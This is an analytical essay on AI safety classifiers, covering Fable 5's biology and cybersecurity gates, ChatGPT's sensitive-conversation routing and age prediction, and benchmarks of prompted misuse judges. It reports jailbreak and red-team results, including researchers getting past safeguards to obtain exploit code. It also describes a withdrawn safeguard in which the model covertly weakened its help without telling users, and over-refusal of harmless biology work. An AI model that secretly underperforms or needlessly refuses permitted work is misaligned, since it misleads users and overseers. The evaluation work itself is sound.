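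Part of the case for a margin rests on costs alone. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful request and A the cost of a false alarm. Passing the request costs pM on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)A, so the gate should fire when

p > A / (A + M).

If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the classifier should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Most of the requests it blocks may then be harmless, even if its probability estimates are perfect. The fallback strengthens the case for this low threshold because a false alarm does less harm when the user still gets an answer from a capable model.

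The other reason for a wide margin is that the developer doesn't know where the classifier errs. Suppose requests lie on a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 100 and the policy covers everything from 50 up. The classifier's score equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. With the threshold at 50, a request at exactly 50 gets through half the time. To catch 99% of such requests, the developer has to lower the threshold to about 27, which also blocks half of the harmless requests at 27. If retraining halves the error, a threshold of 38 catches the same 99%. A better classifier needs a smaller margin, but a developer with a new model and little data on real use doesn't know how large the error is and has to allow for a large one.

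The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 15 points, requests that scored 80 still score about 65 and trigger the gate. The jailbreak mainly lets through requests that were only slightly above the threshold, and those are harmless. Anthropic argues on these grounds that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had unlocked only behavior in the margin, or at most some ambiguous behavior, and not the core of what it wanted to block.

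This reasoning assumes that errors are fairly small shifts along one scale. A modest margin wouldn't catch confident misses like those in Biswas's tests. Blocking a whole subject gives better protection because identifying the subject of a request is easier than judging whether the request is dangerous. A classifier that wasn't trained on a certain route to a pathogen may miss the danger but can probably still recognize that the request is about biology. However, this approach also requires blocking harmless biology requests, such as questions about hay fever.

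### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another classifier, for work on developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up competitors who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. In the original version of this safeguard, Fable 5 limited how effective its help was without telling the user.

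Two days after launch, following a public outcry, Anthropic told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It kept this category of refusals but made it work like the others, with a visible fallback to an Opus model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wrote that it would be much better to drop the category entirely.

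A hidden safeguard has an advantage against attackers. Attackers who get a notice know to try another wording, but they may not realize that a safeguard caused a poor answer. An honest researcher can't tell either, and may conclude that an idea has failed when the safeguard made the answer worse. Hiding the safeguard also hides its false positives, because users can't report wrong flags they never learn about, and a count of fallbacks doesn't include them.

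### Withdrawal and a stricter cybersecurity classifier

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

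Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure measures recall on one known attack that Anthropic had trained the classifier to detect, so it gives little information about other attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no figure.

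Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an idea of the size of this effect. The company, which makes benchmarks, ran the same tests before and after the withdrawal.

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: debugging from logs and other telemetry | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional-services tasks for agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier. The flat result on agent tasks supports this, since a weaker model would probably have done worse there too. The 19-point drop in debugging is surprisingly large. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3% of the software tasks overall. If it did equally well on debugging, the classifier would have had to divert about four-fifths of the debugging tasks to cause that drop. Fewer diversions would be enough if switching models partway through a task also spoiled the work already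 done. Mercor doesn't report how many tasks the classifier diverted.

After the return, Anthropic published the rules that its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to apply.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, other malware, stealing data | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't find | block until Anthropic can verify users |
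| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | debugging, secure coding, incident response, analyzing malware | allow; any block is a false positive |

By this standard, the incident response requests diverted in June were false positives. Some of the list's distinctions are also hard for a classifier to make. Anthropic acknowledges that a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who is doing the work and with what permission, and a prompt doesn't reliably reveal either.

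The rule on finding vulnerabilities is harder still to apply, because it depends on what other companies' models can do. When a rival releases a better model, some requests move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, even though the prompts and the written rule haven't changed. A classifier also can't predict how hard a bug will be to find.

Box points out that a company using Fable 5 to search its own code for bugs will in effect find them only at the rate of the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic answers that a tool that finds bugs no other model can would be just as useful to an attacker.

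### New rules for biology

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail. It then asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. By the time of the announcement, flagged requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

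Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now rarely trigger the biology classifier. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure measures how often the classifier fires. It doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier misses, as an invented example makes clear. Suppose the launch version diverted 100 requests, including all 10 that the new rules still cover. Two quite different updates would both reduce fallbacks by 85%:

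| | Launch version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered requests diverted | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Other requests diverted | 90 | 5 | 12 |
| All fallbacks | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. It doesn't report recall, the share of such requests that the classifier catches, for either version. It also doesn't report how many requests now pass because the new rules permit them and how many pass because a more accurate classifier no longer mistakes them for something worse.

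The figure implies that, if the new classifier still catches every covered request that the old one caught, at most 15 of every 100 fallbacks at launch involved such requests. In that case, at least 85% of the biology requests that Fable 5 diverted at launch were ones that Anthropic is now willing to let it answer.

No one can estimate a miss rate from the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's earlier bioweapon filtering either, because, according to Constantin, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

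Anthropic defends the original choice by saying that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months, including the many users who never ask about biology. It also argues that dangerous and useful biology can look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A skilled attacker can exploit this similarity by presenting a weapons project as ordinary research, and a single success could be catastrophic.

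Critics argue that the classifiers burden the people who could make the most use of the model, such as biologists, who aren't helped by a low average fallback rate. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Outsiders also can't judge whether the blocks were justified, because Anthropic has published the reduction in fallbacks but not the number of harmful requests caught or missed.

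Anthropic plans to verify users in the longer term. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. Verification supplies information about the user that a classifier can't get from the prompt.

### How Anthropic tested Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. The biology figure probably restates the August improvement, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes its biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's.

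For cybersecurity, Anthropic changed a rule as well as the classifier. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, a distinction Anthropic first made for Opus 5. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. This test is cruder than asking whether other models could find the same bug, but a classifier can apply it using only the content it sees. Anthropic still kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor.

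The system card reports several tests of the gate, with labels from different sources. Anthropic measured recall on harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk categories. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they reached the top of its scale. The card doesn't identify who wrote or labelled the examples. Even if a gate flags all of 300 independent examples, its true miss rate on similar ones could still be as high as 1%, and Fomin's results show how much recall can fall on examples from another source.

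Anthropic tested the new rule on vulnerabilities using real traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out and a language model had labeled. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work on source code than Fable 5 did and about as much as Opus 5. The test can detect some failures, since it showed that Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards missed part of the forbidden work on compiled programs. But it can't detect forbidden requests that the probes miss. If the probes pick out 90% of the forbidden requests, and the gate catches all of these and none of the rest, the test will show 100% recall when the true figure is 90%.

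To measure false positives on other defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from the older models Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model labeled which sessions were purely defensive, and Anthropic measured how many of those each gate would block. Fable 5.1's gate blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. If the labeling model shares the classifier's tendency to mistake harmless text for harmful text because of alarming words, it will label some harmless sessions as not purely defensive, and blocks on those sessions won't be counted as false positives.

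The internal robustness test has a firmer basis because its main result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether a text looks harmful. An AI attacker without safety training gets up to 400 calls to the guarded model, learns when the gate has blocked it, and can go back and try something else. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Anthropic tested each model eight times and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

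Outside testers worked on both models:

| Tester | Model | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| External bug bounty | Fable 5 | over 1,000 hours | no universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two days | a jailbreak for single questions, later for some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion of whole tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | about 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | no universal jailbreak and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four exploits with the help of a weaker model |
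| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | over 6,700 prompts | no output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | no working exploits; useful answers to two questions |

UK AISI's result was interim because its testing was still under way when Fable 5 launched. UK AISI got further in a few days than the bug bounty's participants did in over 1,000 hours. None of the external tests in the Fable 5.1 system card was by UK AISI.

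Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. On the scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack then takes and how easy the technique is to find. A powerful jailbreak that only a few experts could discover might therefore rate below critical, in which case Anthropic's claim would not rule it out.

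LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, found that Fable 5.1 still refused harmless biology tasks. On several of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a file in a format commonly used for data on individual cells. LatchBio suggests that the raw data contributed to the refusals. If so, researchers can't avoid the block by rewording their requests. Without a fallback, they may also lose the work done so far.

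### Benchmark scores from two models

The classifiers also made it hard for outsiders to measure how capable Fable 5 is. The evaluation company Vals AI reported a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered about 38% of the whole test, so the classifiers had blocked at least that share of the questions.

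The higher score describes what a user of Anthropic's apps would get, and the lower one what a developer would get without the fallback. Neither measures Fable 5's knowledge of science. A single average can hide the effect of refusals. On the Vals Index, Vals AI's overall measure, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists GPQA and three other benchmarks as the ones the fallback mainly affected.

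Evaluators could also accidentally credit Fable 5 with another model's work, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch between models in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, reported the two cases separately. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap.

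The classifiers diverted every task in ProgramBench, a programming test. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests because Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to investigate misuse and false positives, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions.

Fable 5.1 reduced the problem but did not remove it. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a fallback model helped with 23 of the 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, so about 16 of the 23 had succeeded. These figures hold only for the classifiers then in use, which Anthropic can retrain at any time. When it did so in July, Fable 5's debugging score fell by 19 points.

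## ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations and its age prediction

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 judge what a request is about, but two of OpenAI's systems in ChatGPT have to judge the person writing it. One is a router that switches emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model, much like Anthropic's fallback, except that its purpose is to provide a more careful answer. The other estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Two people can send identical words and need different treatment, so even a system that interprets the text perfectly may treat a user incorrectly.

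### A trigger that widened within a month

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced a plan to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better.

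By the end of the month, OpenAI was describing a broader trigger. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system may switch models when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router acts on each message separately, and a switch is temporary. ChatGPT tells users which model is in use if they ask.

The same message can get different labels under the two descriptions. Someone who writes "My father died last spring and I still miss him" raises an emotional topic but shows no sign of acute distress. The router should not switch models for this message under the first description, but it may under the second. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch. Without a published rule, outsiders can't tell which switches are errors.

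Many paying subscribers were furious that ChatGPT switched them away from their chosen model whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. The Decoder reported that some users traced the switches to a variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety". As with Fable 5's hidden safeguard, users can't report mistaken switches they don't notice.

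In October, OpenAI changed where ChatGPT routes sensitive parts of a conversation. When a user has selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, those parts now go to GPT-5 Instant, which responds faster, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). The change makes false alarms less of a nuisance without reducing how often they happen.

OpenAI later introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risk that becomes clear only over time, initially just for self-harm and harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries have few side effects, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous conversations they help catch.

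### No published accuracy for the router

OpenAI does not appear to have published a recall or false positive rate for the router. The closest figure is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. This figure measures the quality of the answers rather than the router's decisions.

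Routing errors matter less when the default model gives better answers. Suppose the default model used to answer 20% of distressed messages badly and the safer model 5%. Failing to route a distressed message to the safer model then raised the risk of a bad answer by 15 percentage points. If training cuts the default model's rate by 70%, to 6%, the same error raises the risk by only one point. The router could still matter a great deal for people who choose an older model without that training.

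Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports tests of a related feature, which alerts parents when a teenager's conversations suggest a crisis. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. Two accounts that had been in use for weeks produced two alerts each. On one, testers sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource, and the alerts came three hours and three days after the first such disclosure. On the other, they sent 251 such prompts, and both alerts came within an hour.

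One alert can cover many messages, so these numbers don't give a recall of 4 in 792. The institute concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes. OpenAI replied that alerts can arrive only after the parent's and teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute had linked some of its new accounts for less time than that and others for more, but it doesn't say how many of each, so it is hard to say how many of the missing alerts were failures to detect distress.

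### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced age prediction, the second gate, on January 20. A model uses the age the user stated, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use over time to estimate whether the account belongs to a minor. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation among the signals. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave, and it can change, so an adult may lose access to the adult version after using it for months.

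When ChatGPT predicts that a user is under 18, it reduces their exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role-play and content that promotes extreme dieting. Since August 2026, it has also placed these users in a special version of the product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes study tools, reminders to take breaks and stricter limits on romantic or emotionally manipulative language.

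When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it applies the safer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) extends this default to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, and urges European lawmakers to require such a default from every AI provider. It doesn't propose that providers publish their error rates.

An adult can correct a mistake through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. In January, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always" have a fast way to restore full access. However, according to the help page, adults who lost the adult version after an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, but for others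 the option depends on the account.

### One reported error rate

OpenAI has not published how often its age prediction mistakes adults for minors or minors for adults. One open question in Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written when the product launched, was how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the Wall Street Journal reported in about March 2026 that ChatGPT's age prediction system had at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. This is the only reported figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* also relays the Journal's account of these errors. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no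 such system is completely foolproof. The reports don't specify when OpenAI measured the 12%, on which accounts, or how often the system misclassified adults at the same threshold.

Engadget puts the number of teenagers using ChatGPT at around 100 million a week. A 12% miss rate would affect 12 million of them if they all depended on age prediction, but those who state their real age get the protections without it. The age classifier matters most for teenagers who register as adults, and it could miss well over 12% of them, because the stated age is one of its signals.

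The Youth AI Safety Institute tested that case between late August and late September 2026. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13. It acknowledged that age in its replies, and the institute warns that this could lead parents to believe the protections were on.

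If the gate had an independent 88% chance of catching each such account, the chance of it missing even three in a row would be about 0.2%. The reported rate therefore probably doesn't apply to new accounts with an adult birth date. The test doesn't show why, but the gate may need more than a week of history, or it may give the stated age too much weight. The testers were also presumably adults, so any signals they failed to fake would have correctly indicated an adult.

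### Minors treated as adults against adults treated as minors

A lower threshold catches more minors but also restricts more adults. The table below starts from the reported 12% and an invented false positive rate of 5%, because no real one is available. It assumes that 100 million minors and 900 million adults all go through age prediction, and that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

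| Threshold | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 31% (31 million) | 1% (9 million) |
| Starting point | 12% (12 million) | 5% (45 million) |
| Lower | 5% (5 million) | 12% (108 million) |
| Lowest | 2% (2 million) | 22% (200 million) |

Moving from the second row to the third protects 7 million more minors and restricts 63 million more adults, or nine adults for each minor. The next step restricts about 30 more adults for each additional minor it protects. In the last row, two-thirds of the people whom the gate treats as minors are adults.

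OpenAI defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of a user's age, which amounts to a low threshold for treating someone as a minor, but it doesn't publish how much doubt triggers the default. The right threshold also depends on what the age prediction controls. At the time of the Journal's report, OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic conversations, which would make mistaking a minor for an adult more serious than if age prediction mainly limited violent role-play.

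### Labels that OpenAI seldom observes

A specialist can read a request for a nerve agent recipe and decide whether the policy covers it, but can't tell from a homework question whether a 16-year-old or a parent wrote it. OpenAI could compare its predictions with the ages that users state, but those ages are wrong for the minors it most needs to identify. OpenAI says that deploying the system helps it learn which signals improve accuracy, but doesn't explain how it establishes users' true ages.

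Age verification supplies some reliable labels, mostly for adults wrongly placed in the teen version, who have a reason to prove their age. Minors wrongly placed in the adult version rarely appeal because they have a strong incentive not to report the error.

Appeals also undercount wrongly restricted adults. At the starting point in the table, 45 million of the 133 million people whom the gate treats as minors are adults (34%). If a tenth of those adults verify their age, OpenAI learns of errors for only 3.4% of the people treated as minors. A fall in that figure could mean that the gate has improved or that fewer adults are willing to scan their faces. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults who had been placed in the teen version saw verifying their age as an invasion of privacy.

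The adults who appeal are not a random sample either. They probably want something that the teen version restricts, have a camera or an accepted ID, and trust Persona with their image or ID. An adult who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets may never notice the change. A classifier retrained on successful appeals would learn to recognize adults like those who appealed, but might keep misclassifying the rest. OpenAI also stops running age prediction on accounts after verification, so the retrained classifier would not be used on the people who supplied its labels.

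OpenAI could get better evidence by asking the holders of a random sample of accounts to verify their age, including accounts that the gate treats as adult. At the starting point, about 1.4% of the accounts treated as adult belong to minors, so checking 10,000 of them would find about 140 minors if everyone complied. But if two-thirds of the minors refused and no adults did, the estimate of missed minors would be about 4 million instead of 12 million.

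Distress is easier to label from text, at least in part. The institute's three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Clinicians could label a sample of real conversations the same way, although they would be judging what a message calls for, not how its writer feels. Complaints are a poor substitute for such labels, because people complain when the router switches them against their wishes, but someone in distress whom the router misses is unlikely to report it. An operator who relied on complaints would therefore tend to set the threshold too high.

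### Errors that fall on particular groups

An average error rate can conceal a group for whom age prediction works badly. A false positive rate of 5% among adults could consist of 3% for nine-tenths of them and 23% for the remaining tenth. That tenth might include teachers who prepare middle-school lessons, parents who help with homework and 18-year-olds whose habits have changed little since they were 17. The classifier probably also misclassifies 17-year-olds as adults more often than it does 13-year-olds. OpenAI has published no breakdown of errors that would confirm or refute either pattern.

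For the router, differences in language matter more. Some people describe a crisis plainly, while others hint at it, joke about it or write in a second language. A classifier that has learned the words people use when they describe distress openly would miss many less direct messages. It would also wrongly reroute conversations with novelists and nurses who use the same words in their work. Testing for these errors requires examples from each group, labeled by people who know how its members express distress.

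The same activity can also suggest different ages in different places and seasons. A user who is active at eleven on a weekday morning is less likely to be a schoolchild in term time than in the holidays. OpenAI said in January 2026 that age prediction would reach the European Union within weeks, but in May it still described the launch there as coming "soon". If the classifier was trained mainly on American accounts, school hours, holidays and homework in Europe would differ from the patterns in its training data, and OpenAI would need verified ages from each country to measure the loss of accuracy.

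## Classifiers compared with the model's own judgment

The model a classifier guards is usually more capable than the classifier and reads the same text, so a company could rely on the model's own judgment instead. That judgment includes refusing, labelling and reviewing, and a model can do one of these well and another badly.

Suppose a user asks for an email that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords, says it is for staff training, and later asks how to send it to 5,000 addresses. The model refuses by not writing the email. To label the request, the company uses the model as a prompted judge, showing it the request in a fresh conversation and asking whether it is harmful. To review the exchange, the company waits until the model has replied, then asks it to assess the whole conversation, including the question about the 5,000 addresses.

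### Labelling a request harmful and then answering it

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared prompted judges with specialized products. Its dataset, BELLS, has 990 prompts in 11 categories of harm, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful. It also has more than 5,000 disguised versions, which use encodings such as Base64, story and role-play templates, or wording that an attacking model refined over several attempts. The judges were six general models given one plain instruction, to classify the prompt as harmful or benign.

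The score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms:

score = ¼D + ¼J + ½(1 − F),

where D is recall on direct harmful prompts, J is recall on jailbreaks and F is the false positive rate on direct harmless prompts. The table shows eight of the eleven systems. The paper's summary appears to have the two recall columns the wrong way round, so the columns here follow its breakdown by category.

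| System | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | False positives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3, prompted | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large, prompted | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
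| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models scored higher than all five specialized products, though Mistral Large's lead over NeMo is far smaller than the margin of error. NeMo is also a prompted judge, but it uses the older GPT-3.5 and a more elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general capability matters more than specialized training for detecting misuse.

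The comparison puts LLM Guard and Prompt Guard at a disadvantage because their developers built them to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, not plain requests for a bomb recipe. But it also favors such products in one way, because F covers only direct prompts and the score therefore ignores false alarms on harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team's own post about the study, reports that some of these products flag anything inside such a template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

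The judges did worst where their standard for harm differed from the dataset's. They flagged every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only 3% to 30% of the harmful prompts in the "expert advice" category. Lakera Guard flagged 43% of those prompts and Llama Guard 4 flagged 47%. A judge given no policy beyond the word "harmful" applies its own standard, so a company with unusual rules would have to write them into the judge's prompt.

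Mariaccia and colleagues also checked whether each model's behavior matched the label it had given the prompt. The two conflicted on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok 2. A conflict could be either an answer to a prompt the model had labelled harmful or a refusal of one it had labelled benign, but the paper's abstract describes the conflicts as harmful requests that the models answered. The test also included borderline prompts. The share of recognized harmful requests that the models answered could therefore be quite different from these figures.

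If a model recognizes that a request is harmful but answers anyway, a simple remedy is to ask it for a label and block the answer if the label is "harmful". That doesn't help if the model never recognizes the harm. Anthropic's alignment research also notes that these two failures need different safeguards. Mariaccia and colleagues also tried a vote among three models, which raised recall from 90% for the best single model to 94%, but on only 100 prompts.

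### A larger comparison with newer products

The advantage of general models had shrunk by June 2026. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured the errors, speed and price of 33 systems from 17 developers, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama Guard 4 among the systems tested. The best general models and the best specialized systems both caught 93% to 96% of undisguised harmful content, with similarly low false positive rates, and the typical specialized system was about five times as fast.

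Part of the change comes from the choice of products, since the earlier study included several that were not meant for undisguised requests. The newer test may also be so easy that it can't distinguish between the best systems. Waibl and colleagues left borderline prompts out of their 1,400 requests, so the test can't show which kind of classifier handles difficult cases better. Its 300 harmless requests are too few to confirm the very low false positive rate that a blocking gate needs.

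General models kept an advantage over specialized systems on jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues tested both on about 6,400 prompts, made by disguising 720 requests with 13 techniques, and on other jailbreak collections. The median general model caught more attacks on three of four datasets and had fewer false alarms, but closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much as the specialized systems. On prompt injections, the two best dedicated detectors did better than the general models.

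General knowledge plausibly helps most when a classifier has to decode a prompt or identify the request behind a story before judging it. The test doesn't cover adaptive attackers, because the prompts were fixed in advance. All the general models also used the same instruction, and results for Fomin's Llama judge showed that recall can change a lot with the wording.

### How Fable 5.1 answers without its classifiers

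Public rankings of how often models refuse rarely separate a model's own refusals from those caused by safety classifiers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include safety classifiers, and open models without them. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), the leading open model produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 cybersecurity prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. Safety classifiers may account for some of that difference too.

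The system card for Fable 5.1 isolates the model's own judgment better, because Anthropic ran one set of tests without the additional classifiers it uses in production. The test prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) on the developer API, and nearly the same system prompt as at launch on Claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Same, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Same, Claude.ai |
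|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's unsafe answers from 5.33% to 0.47% without any retraining. The refusal rates also help explain the complaints about Fable 5 blocking questions about hay fever and mitochondria. Without its classifiers, the model refused almost no harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so those blocks reflect the classifiers' wide safety margin rather than excessive caution in the model.

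These results come from prompts that Anthropic chose, judged under the policy it trained the model to follow, so they are weak evidence of how the model would apply another company's rules. Many of Fable 5.1's errors are also close to a disputed boundary. In one test, the model declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but explained in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's grader is designed to count many such answers as failures, even when they discourage drug use.

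Fable 5.1 did worse in longer conversations. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 play users who followed a written plan to steer the model towards harm. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases on the API (±14 points) and in 94% on Claude.ai. For child safety, the figures were 84% and 100%. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes abandoned a limit it had set earlier. It was also somewhat more likely than its predecessor to accept a harmful request presented as academic or historical work.

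### Judging the answer instead of the request

Some of these errors arise because the model has to guess a user's intent when deciding whether to refuse. A question about how thieves open hotel doors without a key could come from a thief, a hotel manager or a worried guest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, which teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can, whoever is asking.

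The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about the written policy before answering. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalizes unsafe ones in proportion to how severe the harm would be. Indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative, also earns a reward.

A simple rule with these properties multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. Here are invented scores for the hotel question:

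| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for opening the door | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
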